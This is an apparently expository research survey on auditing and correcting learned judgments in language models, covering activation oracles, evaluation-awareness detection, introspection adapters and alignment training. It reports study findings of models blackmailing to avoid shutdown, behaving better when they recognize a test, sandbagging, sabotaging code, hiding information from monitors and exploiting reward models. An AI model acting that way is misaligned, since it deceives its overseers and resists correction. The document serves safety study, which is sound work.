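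Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess, because they were never trained to express uncertainty. A question can also suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar oracles and found that simple rewording changed the oracles' scores by up to 10 percentage points.

An oracle can also learn to miss information in a model's activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". They then trained a separate oracle on each version's activations, expecting it to specialize in that version. On the models trained only to hint at their word, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on models with a different word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on models with the same word named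 it only 35% of the time.

A probe could still read the word from the failing oracle's activations, so the information was there. The probability of the right word recovered most when Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's training changes from a group of its middle layers. They also trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". The oracle trained on the "leaf" model missed "leaf" but could read "moon", and the oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse. The effect was smaller when the models had also learned to refuse questions about the word. The experiments covered only one base model.

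A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the word, which left a trace in nearly all the training activations but almost never affected the correct answers. The same could happen with a stored judgment that affects a model's activations on most inputs. An auditor looking for the effects of fine-tuning would do better to use an oracle trained on the earlier version of the model, although this would not help with judgments that version already had.

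### What a model can put into words

Tools that answer in words may work best for information that the model itself can easily express. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such information with a method called the Jacobian lens. Like the logit lens, it turns an activation into a ranked list of words. But it first estimates how a small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts:

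$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

The lens then multiplies the activation by $J_\ell$ and passes the result through the model's output layer. Averaging over prompts shows what the activation generally makes the model likely to say, now or later, rather than its effect in one context. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations made up of a few of these word directions. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

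Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes experiments that changed these representations. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8, and "spider" appears in the J-space although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer became 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to separate questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, so the model apparently used one representation to answer all four.

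Most of the model's activity lies outside the J-space. When the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents at every token, multi-step reasoning fell to almost zero, but the model still wrote fluently, classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. In another test, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was reading a Spanish passage. The model then named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but continued the passage in Spanish.

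The model classified sentiment without its J-space, so it might also apply a practised judgment, such as a learned bias about loan applicants, without representing the reason in words it could report. This is an inference from other tasks, and nobody has shown it for the loan model. Such a judgment would be harder to audit, but an auditor could still look for it with probes trained on labelled examples.

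Another tool may be able to read information that a model can't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. The model was more accurate when it received natural language explanations of its own activations than when it received the essays themselves. The same was true for the age of bloggers and the period of old books. Mossing also helped develop the original method, so this isn't an independent check.

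### A test with known answers

Measures of evaluation awareness are hard to check because nobody knows which prompts a model has recognized as tests. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognizes a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. When the system prompt said that the model was not being evaluated, the model used the sign in less than 1% of answers on every benchmark tested this way.

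The researchers then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations. They used ten probes, 22 readings from the Jacobian lens and several questions to an activation oracle. They built all of these on the original model, so none could have learned what the sign meant. The table shows the AUC (0.5 is chance) for the best version of each method, using activations from just before the model begins reasoning.

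| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable. Selecting the best of many versions makes these figures look better than an auditor could expect on a new model. The BBH results are also doubtful because each prompt begins with one of two words, and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

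The sign is an imperfect label, though. It appeared mostly on prompts that look like exam questions and rarely on tests in which the model uses tools, even when the model was told in the system prompt that it was being evaluated. The methods might therefore have missed only a learned response to exam formats, not a general recognition of tests. The researchers didn't test natural language autoencoders. The earlier evidence for those came from differences between groups of prompts, which are easier to detect than awareness on a single prompt.

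### From one activation to a stored judgment

A tool might report that a model is weighing the risk to third parties as it answers a question about fireworks. Even an accurate report may reveal little about the model's judgments, because almost any model would represent that risk if the question mentioned a crowd. A stored judgment would also have to appear in other situations and affect the model's choices.

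An auditor can test how a model judges risk to third parties by using pairs of inputs that differ only in that risk, drawn from unrelated areas such as medicine, travel and finance. If the reading from the activations and the model's choice both shift in the same direction across these areas, the model probably applies a general judgment. If they shift together only in finance, a narrower heuristic is more likely. If the reading shifts but the choice doesn't, the model represents the risk without giving it much weight. The change from "vodka" to "champagne" was a small test of this kind, and it ruled out the word "vodka", the most obvious cue, as the sole cause of the Russian reply.

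A second approach is to run two versions of a model on the same prompts and compare their activations. Bersia and Gaintseva calculated the average difference

$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_{\text{base}}(x_i)\big)$$

In this version of the method, the two averages could cover different numbers of examples. Features particular to one prompt tend to cancel, while a change that fine-tuning made on all the prompts remains in the difference between the averages. When the model was giving hints about its secret word, reading this difference through the output layer often pointed to the word. The word was harder to find on unrelated prompts, and in some cases the result was close to chance. A disposition may leave little trace in the activations until a prompt makes it relevant, so the auditor still has to choose the prompts well.

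Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracles such differences for models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports. An auditing agent could typically use the descriptions to identify the subject of the fine-tuning, but not to tell that anything was wrong with the model. Anthropic also found "fraud" and "secretly" in the J-space of a model trained to sabotage code, even on ordinary coding requests, but found nothing similar in the unmodified model. This is better evidence of a lasting disposition than any one of those readings, because the requests gave no visible reason for the words to appear.

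The third approach is to change the model's activations and see how its behavior changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model usually gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one. They edited explanations of one activation to describe a penalty instead of a reward, then steered the model along the resulting difference. The model gave odd numbers much more often. However, its response to the reward depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The response is therefore poor evidence of a general judgment about rewards.

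An intervention can also show that good behaviour depends on something other than the judgment it seems to express. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, but never did. Its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional" as it read the scenario. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed these and related representations, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Unless suppressing them impaired the model in some other way, its restraint depended partly on recognizing the test, not just on a stored judgment against blackmail.

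All three approaches require extra runs of the model, and a better reading of a single run may not replace them. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and selected those it got wrong. They removed the hint and ran the model again to determine whether it had caused each error, and tested whether a tool that explains the model's activations could identify this. The tool's scores did not improve after early training, or when the researchers gave it activations from more layers and tokens. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt.

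## Asking the model, and reading its weight changes

An auditor can also ask a model about its judgments. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller but certain one. The examples showed only the choices and never described them as risky. When asked about their attitude to risk, with no hint of the training in the prompt, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. Researchers call this ability behavioural self-awareness, a term that refers only to the accuracy of the description and not to consciousness.

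*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) gives two possible explanations for such a report. The model may have some access to its own tendency, or the training that made it take risks may also have made it describe itself as a risk-taker. The test is also coarse, because a model that guesses between "risk-seeking" and "risk-averse" will be right half the time. A stored judgment has a strength as well as a direction, so a better test would have the model report both.

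### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chooses between two condos, and Thor between two refrigerators. A given decision-maker's options always differ on the same five attributes, such as size and ceiling height for condos. Each attribute has a random weight between −100 and 100, and the decision-maker picks the option with the higher weighted total.

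The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing the models the weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each decision-maker. The researchers used these choices to estimate the weights the models were using, as an auditor would for the choice between flats. The estimates correlated with the original random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the weights. In separate prompts, the models reported how heavily they would weigh each attribute, without making a choice.

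This directly tests whether a model can state a stored judgment, because the researchers can measure the judgment from the model's choices and compare it with the model's statement. The models can't guess the weights from common sense, since Macbeth is as likely to want a small, dark condo as a large, bright one. They also can't infer the weights from their earlier choices, because they never chose and reported in the same prompt. The comparison uses the weights each model actually learned, so a failure to learn the intended weights doesn't count as a false report.

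Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report weights accurately for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half, as well as on 100 decision-makers who had not appeared in the fine-tuning. For these 100, the models had to rely on their existing ideas of what each would want. The table shows the correlation between reported and used weights before and after the self-report training.

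| Weights | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | GPT-4o-mini before | GPT-4o-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted by fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Not implanted | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Copies of the models without the fine-tuning reported weights that barely correlated with the implanted ones (0.10 and −0.01), so the correlations in the first row can't come from background knowledge. The reports are still far from exact. A correlation of 0.54 means they account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in similar studies of people is about 0.80.

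The second row is harder to interpret. When a model chooses a cereal for Jean Valjean, common sense about what he would like could determine both its choices and its report, and another model might report the same weights just as well. The weights in both rows also belong to characters the model is imitating, and each applies to only one kind of choice, so they are narrower than a general judgment about something like risk to third parties. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models find the weights by introspection, since the fine-tuning may have taught them the choices and the matching descriptions together.

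### Self-descriptions that fit any assistant

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked whether a model's description of its behaviour is really about that model. They ran nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine public tests of behaviour such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. In the sycophancy test, they measured how often a model gives up a correct answer in each exam subject when the user objects. The model then predicted these rates. Good predictions would be higher for the subjects in which the model gives in more often.

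They compared each model's predictions about itself with its answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general", and with the average of what the other models said about themselves. If a model has special knowledge of its own behaviour, its predictions about itself should be the most accurate. The table gives the average correlation between each of the three and the tested model's behaviour.

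| Information given | Model about itself | Model about AI in general | Other models about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the test questions improved predictions, but asking a model about itself gave no advantage. Averaging the other models' measured behaviour, without asking any model, worked much better, with a correlation of 0.53. Giving a model its own record on other parts of the test raised its correlation to only 0.19, while a separate model given the same record reached 0.28. Larger models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour.

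These comparisons mean little if all models behave alike, because a generic description would then be correct. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in each test is particular to one model. If $r$ is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the other models' average, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, the estimate is

$$1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2.$$

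This share was about 4% on a test of which exam subjects models find hard, so there was almost nothing particular to know. It was about 97% on tests of whether agents follow company policy. Self-predictions were weak there too, but the models saw only the start of each interaction and would have had to predict the rest.

The predictions showed some sign of information particular to the model. After the researchers accounted for the other models' behaviour, predictions based on the test questions still correlated with the model's own behaviour at 0.12. They warn that a careful reading of the questions could produce this correlation without self-knowledge. Asking a model about itself more clearly produced flattering answers. Given only a description of the situation, its predictions of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower for itself than for AI agents in general.

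Training on records of the models' own behaviour helped only a little. Four models learned to predict the kind of result they had trained on, but the improvement didn't transfer broadly to other tests or other forms of the question. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so their answers partly described how they had behaved before it.

### Whether implanted dispositions are easier to report

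Betley and colleagues studied implanted dispositions, while Blandfort and Pawar mostly studied dispositions that models acquired in ordinary training, which probably explains part of the disagreement. A model trained to give condo attributes randomly chosen weights differs from other assistants in a way that a generic answer would miss, and it learned that difference recently from a few thousand examples. A tendency from ordinary training may have developed alongside many others, with no examples that isolate it.

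Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, show how simple an implanted disposition can be. They fine-tuned models with low-rank adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen network. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, the adapted layer computes

$$\left(W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA\right)x,$$

where $\alpha$ is a scaling constant and $r$, the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. With rank 1, $A$ is a single row and $B$ a single column. The adapter then reads one number from the input and adds that multiple of one fixed direction to the output.

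With only a rank-1 adapter in one layer, a model trained on risky choices described itself correctly in 100% of answers, the same as with a rank-32 adapter in every layer. For a model trained to write insecure code, the figures were 85% with the small adapter and 82% with the large one. On a game in which the model tries to make the user say a secret word, the small adapter did somewhat worse (66% and 56% for two words, compared with 72% and 68%). The small-adapter figures are for the best single layer in each case.

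Steering with one constant direction had nearly the same effect as the small adapter, which supports the less impressive explanation of Betley and colleagues' result. A direction that makes the model favour risk could lead it both to choose the risky lottery and to answer "risk" when asked the test question "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", without the model examining its own behaviour. The directions for risky choices and insecure code were almost unrelated, and swapping one for the other produced a correct self-description only 10% to 22% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues found no general self-awareness feature that an auditor could switch on to reveal other dispositions.

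One constant direction probably can't explain Plunkett and colleagues' results, because their models had to store 500 separate weights. But their study differs from Blandfort and Pawar's in other ways too. Questions about lying invite denial more than questions about a preference for low ceilings do. A model may also use an attribute's weight within a single choice, whereas Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a rate across many situations isn't represented in any one forward pass. The two studies alone therefore can't show how much of their disagreement comes from implanting the disposition.

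### Adapters that describe what changed

Instead of relying on whatever a model can already report, researchers can train it to describe its own fine-tuning. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their method diff interpretation tuning. They start with a base model and make thousands of fine-tuned versions, each with a known change. They then train one adapter that works with all of them. When the adapter is added to version $M_i$, written $M_i \oplus A$, it should answer a question $q$ with the right description $y_i$ of what changed. Training minimizes the average of

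$$-\log P_{M_i\oplus A}(y_i\mid q).$$

The input is therefore the changed model and a question, and the output is text. An activation oracle instead receives activations from another run. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapter reads the weight change or the activations that the change produces.

In their main test, each version had learned to mention a hidden topic, such as basketball, but only when the user's message began with a particular code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 of these versions and tested it on 100 others with new topics. When asked about their topic, the Qwen3-4B versions averaged 4.76 on a five-point scale with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character at a random place in the message instead of a code, even though it had never been trained on that kind of trigger.

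The topic adapter failed on a different kind of change. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to recover the headline behind a collection of news stories that a model had learned to write. This adapter scored 4.22 on new headlines but only 1.22 on hidden topics, and the topic adapter scored only 1.25 on headlines. A model with no adapter scores about as low, so each adapter's descriptions were nearly always wrong for the kind of change it wasn't trained on.

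Another adapter, trained to name the code that triggers a hidden topic, got none right in 100 attempts on each of five models. The researchers think naming the trigger may be harder than naming the topic. A model can reveal the topic by producing some of the behaviour, but to name the trigger it may have to work backwards through whatever computation recognizes it. An auditor may therefore get a correct report of a behaviour that leaves out when it occurs.

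### Reports on unfamiliar behaviours

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a wider range of changes. The eight categories of change included odd habits, behaviours with triggers, harmful role-play, simple decision rules and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Most categories had about 100 fine-tuned models. The adapter first learned to describe the implanted behaviour when asked general questions such as "Are there any unusual characteristics you display only for certain types of prompts?" In a second stage, another language model scored the adapter's answers on models the adapter hadn't been trained on, and further training favoured accurate answers over invented ones.

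This adapter transferred to behaviours and training methods it had not seen, though unevenly:

- *Concealed behaviours.* AuditBench is a collection of 56 test models with behaviours that their developers trained them not to admit. An auditing agent identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. It could make ten guesses per model.
- *Encrypted requests.* Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. A summary of the adapter's answers included the right behaviour among five guesses 57.8% of the time, but the answers never mentioned the cipher.
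- *Exploiting reward models.* One model had learned to exploit dozens of reward-model biases. The adapter revealed 16 of 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but never reported the aim that connected them.

The last result matters most for stored judgments because a model's list of many separate habits may omit the general disposition behind them. An auditor who corrected the habits one by one might leave that disposition in place.

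False reports are a serious problem. Shenoy and colleagues found that the adapter tends to falsely report behaviours similar to those in its training data. One summary for a cipher model correctly listed uncritical compliance with requests, but its top-ranked claim, that the model downplays medical emergencies, was a common false report. The mix of training examples also affects the answers. When it included many harmless personas, adapters reported the behaviours in one group of AuditBench models 25.6% of the time, down from 40.5%. The researchers think the harmless examples made the adapters less likely to predict harmful behaviour.

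The clearest figures on false reports come from sandbagging. For two models that sandbagged, 33.0% of answers claimed sandbagging, though usually of the wrong kind. For AuditBench models, which had other problems, 15.8% of answers claimed it. At these rates, if half of the models an auditor examines are sandbagging, a single answer claiming sandbagging would be right that the model sandbags about two-thirds of the time. If only one in ten is sandbagging, it would be right about 19% of the time. Many answers from the same model give better evidence than one. However, Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless models to compare with, and they warn that the difference in rates might come from an incidental similarity in training.

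### A separate reader for weight changes

Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, object that earlier adapters readily invent descriptions for weight changes that contain no information. They instead trained a complete model, the Reader, which starts as a copy of Qwen3-14B. To examine a fine-tuned version, they subtract the original weights from the new ones and temporarily add the difference to the Reader's own weights:

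$$\Delta\theta=\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{original}},\qquad \theta_{\text{reading}}=\theta_{\text{Reader}}+\Delta\theta.$$

The Reader then answers a general request to describe what the model learned from the change. The request's wording doesn't depend on the change, so it can't reveal the answer.

Training used 8,592 weight changes that added a fact and 8,592 that added a behaviour, each made from eight examples. A quarter of each training batch contained either no change or random noise, for which the correct answer was that there was nothing to report. The Reader quickly learned to assign a high probability to that answer. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often the Reader would invent a behaviour when writing freely.

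The Reader did poorly on 100 new facts and 100 new behaviours. Chen and colleagues generated 100 descriptions of each change and counted a success if at least one gave the complete fact or behaviour. By this measure, the Reader succeeded on 2% of facts and 16% of behaviours. An auditor who didn't know the answer would also have to work out which of the 100 descriptions was correct. The test behaviours came from the same generated collection as the training behaviours, so the 16% doesn't measure success on unfamiliar kinds of behaviour.

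A more sensitive test shows that the Reader does extract some specific information. The researchers gave it the correct description and measured the loss per token with the matching weight change, with a different change of the same type, and with no change. Compared with no change, the matching change lowered the loss by 0.223, but the wrong one also lowered it by 0.097, so over two-fifths of the benefit came from having any real change. The remaining 0.126 makes each token of the correct description about 13% more likely on average, which is far too little for the Reader to write the description reliably.

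The low scores don't prove that the Reader is worse than the adapters. Chen and colleagues required complete descriptions of varied behaviours. Goel and colleagues asked for a single topic or headline, and Shenoy and colleagues accepted answers that named the right general type of behaviour. All three groups used language models to grade the descriptions.

### Judgments formed in pretraining

These methods suit an auditor who wants to know what a particular round of fine-tuning did. Imprint Reader needs the original weights to calculate how fine-tuning changed them. The adapters don't use the original model when they answer, but they are trained on many known changes to it and then work on other models fine-tuned from the same base.

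Comparing weights before and after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, doesn't isolate a single judgment, because the starting weights are random and the difference includes everything the model learned. Researchers also lack a large set of models that differ from one another in one known pretrained judgment. They can implant a judgment and train an adapter to report it, but an adapter that works for a recent, isolated change may not work for a judgment learned from millions of documents.

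Shenoy and colleagues tested part of this problem with two AuditBench behaviours. The adapter reported a behaviour in 22% to 26% of answers when the behaviour was added to the model after the adapter's training, and in 8% to 10% when the behaviour was already in the base model throughout that training. Without an adapter the rate was 0%, so reports are possible even without a before-and-after difference. But these behaviours also came from fine-tuning, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. When they applied an adapter to an ordinary base model, many of the behaviours it reported were invented ones from its training examples.

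Plunkett and colleagues' method measures a model's existing weights from its choices, so it requires no earlier version of the model for comparison. An auditor could train the model to report some of these weights and test its reports on others. The auditor would still need another way to find the training examples, and accurate reports would be evidence of self-knowledge only if another model answered the same questions about the first less accurately.

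## Correcting a stored judgment

When an auditor corrects a premise in a trained policy, the conclusions that premise once supported may not change. If someone changed the relative value of kings and ordinary pieces in Samuel's checkers program, new searches would use the new value immediately, and any choice that depended on it could change. But positions the program had already saved would keep the scores computed from the old value. Much of what a trained network has learned may resemble those saved scores, with conclusions stored separately from the premises that once supported them.

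Developers can correct a stored judgment by editing the weights that hold a premise, intervening on the activations, retraining the policy on examples of better choices, or training it on the reasons for those choices. These methods differ in how far the correction spreads to other cases and in what else they damage.

### Editing a single fact

Facts are useful for measuring both because it is usually clear what else should change. Knowledge editing alters a small part of a model's weights so that the model gives a new answer to one question. If an edit moves a footballer to a club abroad, the model should also name a different league for him, but the same nationality. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) named these further changes ripple effects and introduced a benchmark for them, RippleEdits. The method that did best on it put the new fact in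 the prompt and left the weights unchanged, probably because the model could then use the fact as a premise when working out each answer.

Editing a fact in a model's weights still often fails to change the facts that follow from it. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on 839 edits. Llama 3 8B gave the edited fact correctly 94% to 99% of the time, but got its logical consequences right only 54% to 72% of the time. The second range probably overstates how far an edit spreads on its own, because every method was also given related facts to change. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to work out which other facts should change. In the same comparison, adding it to an existing method raised accuracy on logical consequences only from 60.5% to 62.7%.

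In a separate analysis of five methods on GPT-J, Huang and colleagues also measured damage. Let $C$ be the facts that should change after an edit and $K$ the facts that should stay the same. They calculated

$$\text{spread} = \frac{\text{facts in } C \text{ with the right new answer}}{|C|}, \qquad \text{damage} = \frac{\text{facts in } K \text{ that went from right to wrong}}{|K|}.$$

Spread averaged 62.5% and damage 64.7%, so an edit was about as likely to break a fact it should have left alone as to update one that depended on it. Damage was more common where the network represented the facts in $K$ close together. The paper's own method plans the changes to all the related facts jointly, limits changes that come close to facts in $K$, and rejects the roughly 4% of edits that look unworkable. It achieved the 72% above, but got the edited fact itself right slightly less often than the best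 earlier methods did.

Damage can also reach facts about different people or places if the network represents them similarly. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) notes that tests limited to the edited entity often miss this. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) studied removing knowledge instead of replacing it. They tested eight methods for making a model forget topics in biology, using about 353,000 questions at varying distances from those topics. All eight lowered accuracy more on closely related topics than on distant ones. The pattern was nearly the same in three other models, so it seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

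A corrected judgment is harder to check than a corrected fact. Nobody can list everything that should change when a model gives more weight to risks to third parties, so an auditor may not notice that the change is incomplete.

### Intervening on the activations

Changes to activations can spread more consistently to related answers. For example, replacing "France" with "China" in Claude's activations changed its answers to several questions about the country. Such a change affects what later layers compute from the altered activations, but not conclusions that the network stores separately.

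In 2023, Turner and colleagues showed that the same approach can redirect a goal. They studied a network trained to find cheese in mazes. The cheese was always near the top right corner during training, so the network learned both to approach cheese and to head for that corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network might go to either place. The researchers found eleven channels that track the cheese's position, and by changing the activations in them, they could often draw the network towards a place with no cheese, without retraining it. Their control was only partial because the network also stored the cheese's position in other channels and still tended to head for the corner.

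Interventions of this kind, like the altered plans in the Sokoban agent, last only as long as someone applies them on every forward pass. Steering also changes how strongly a judgment counts in general, without teaching the network when the judgment applies. Steering Leela away from safe play helped it solve many puzzles it had failed, but made it fail others it had solved, presumably including some where caution was right.

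### Retraining on examples

Retraining makes a change permanent, but it's hard to predict how far the change will extend. KataGo's developers trained it on positions from the ring attack, and new versions of the attack still worked. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that the effects of training can also spread too far, in a case they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AIs should enslave humans. It did so about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions. A model trained on similar code, but with users asking for the flaws for a security class, also wrote insecure code but didn't start giving disturbing answers to unrelated questions.

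This control suggests that the model learned something about the assistant as well as about code. An assistant that harms its users would write unexplained security flaws. If a disposition to harm users is shared across domains, strengthening it in one domain strengthens it in the others. The reason an example implies for an action can therefore matter as much as the action itself.

A correction might spread in the same way. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that training models on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits improved their behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training, and that the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure. Developers would hope for such a wide effect, but it can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change.

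Narrow training doesn't always have broad effects. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, answer harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. In 60 training steps, the rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% on these requests but barely rose on ordinary requests. Severe misalignment on unrelated questions stayed near zero. The training also penalized harmful answers to ordinary requests, which may have kept the change narrow. But severe misalignment also stayed near zero when the researchers trained the model to cheat on coding tasks, where no such penalty applied.

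Casademunt and colleagues, in 2025, used an internal intervention to control how far training spreads. They first looked for directions in the activations that represent unwanted concepts. If $v$ is such a direction, with length 1, they replaced each activation $h$ during fine-tuning with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v,$$

which removes the part of $h$ that lies along $v$. Gradient descent then gains nothing by using the concept and has to fit the examples in some other way. After training, the model runs without the intervention. On the insecure code, this reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without harming performance on the training task. The method depends on someone recognizing the unwanted concept in advance. It also stops a new disposition from forming, which may be easier than removing one that a model acquired in pretraining.

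### Training on reasons

If models generalize from the reasons that examples imply, developers could try stating the reasons. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains a model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. A model first receives a request with the relevant rules and writes a chain of thought that applies them, followed by an answer. Another model, also given the rules, selects the good responses. Developers then train the model on these responses to produce both the reasoning and the answer from the request alone. Finally, during reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the rules scores the answers.

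This is a form of context distillation in which the model is trained to produce the reasoning as well as the answer. *STAR-S* (2026) repeats a similar cycle several times, and each round of training helps the model write better reasoning for the next. The model's scores for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) rose steadily over the rounds.

A model can learn to apply a rule without learning what the rule is for. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations add anything to examples of good behaviour. In each test, an AI agent could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often versions of Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three such tests.

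| Further training | Approximate size | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The assistant avoids the unethical option in both of the 30-million-token sets, so the difference between 15% and 3% must come from the rest of its responses. The result for advice is more surprising, because there the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it. The content of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without this step,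 the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the responses in other ways, so we can't credit the whole effect to better reasons.

Training a model on situations close to a test can hide a problem instead of correcting it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A low rate of blackmail is therefore weak evidence that a model's general judgment has improved.

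Developers can also teach a model reasons by training it on documents before it learns to act as an assistant. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about the constitution, along with fictional stories in which AIs behave well. The stories explain why the characters act as they do and aren't about blackmail. Training on both lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar approach that had less success. A model was trained on 230,000 documents that show AIs choosing the right action and explain why they avoid the alternative. After further training in mathematics and coding, it behaved about as well on most realistic tests as a model trained on documents about AIs choosing the wrong action. Blackmail was one of the few exceptions, and the good examples did help there. The two experiments used different documents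 and models, and OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Any of these differences could explain the different results.

### Reasons or a better heuristic

A model that stops blackmailing people may have learned why blackmail is wrong, or it may have learned a better heuristic, such as listing ethical objections before it acts. Kutasov and colleagues turned off the model's separate thinking phase in their training data, but the responses still contained explanations. An auditor could make the trained model choose an action without writing an explanation. If misbehaviour returned, the improvement would depend on writing out reasons. If it didn't, the auditor would still need to test cases where different motives lead to different choices.

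Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a test of this kind in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model can follow a charter that shares out the work fairly or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers first trained each model on documents about one of these motives, then on 8,192 assignments where both motives lead to the same crew. They tested the models on assignments where the motives conflict. A model trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and one trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Because both models were trained on the same assignments, the documents must have determined which motive each model learned from those assignments.

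The motive was fragile, though. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Its answers in conversation still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so asking the model would not have revealed the change that appeared in its choices. Raising the cost of the charter's choice had little effect on the model trained without the conflicting examples, but a large effect on the one trained with them.

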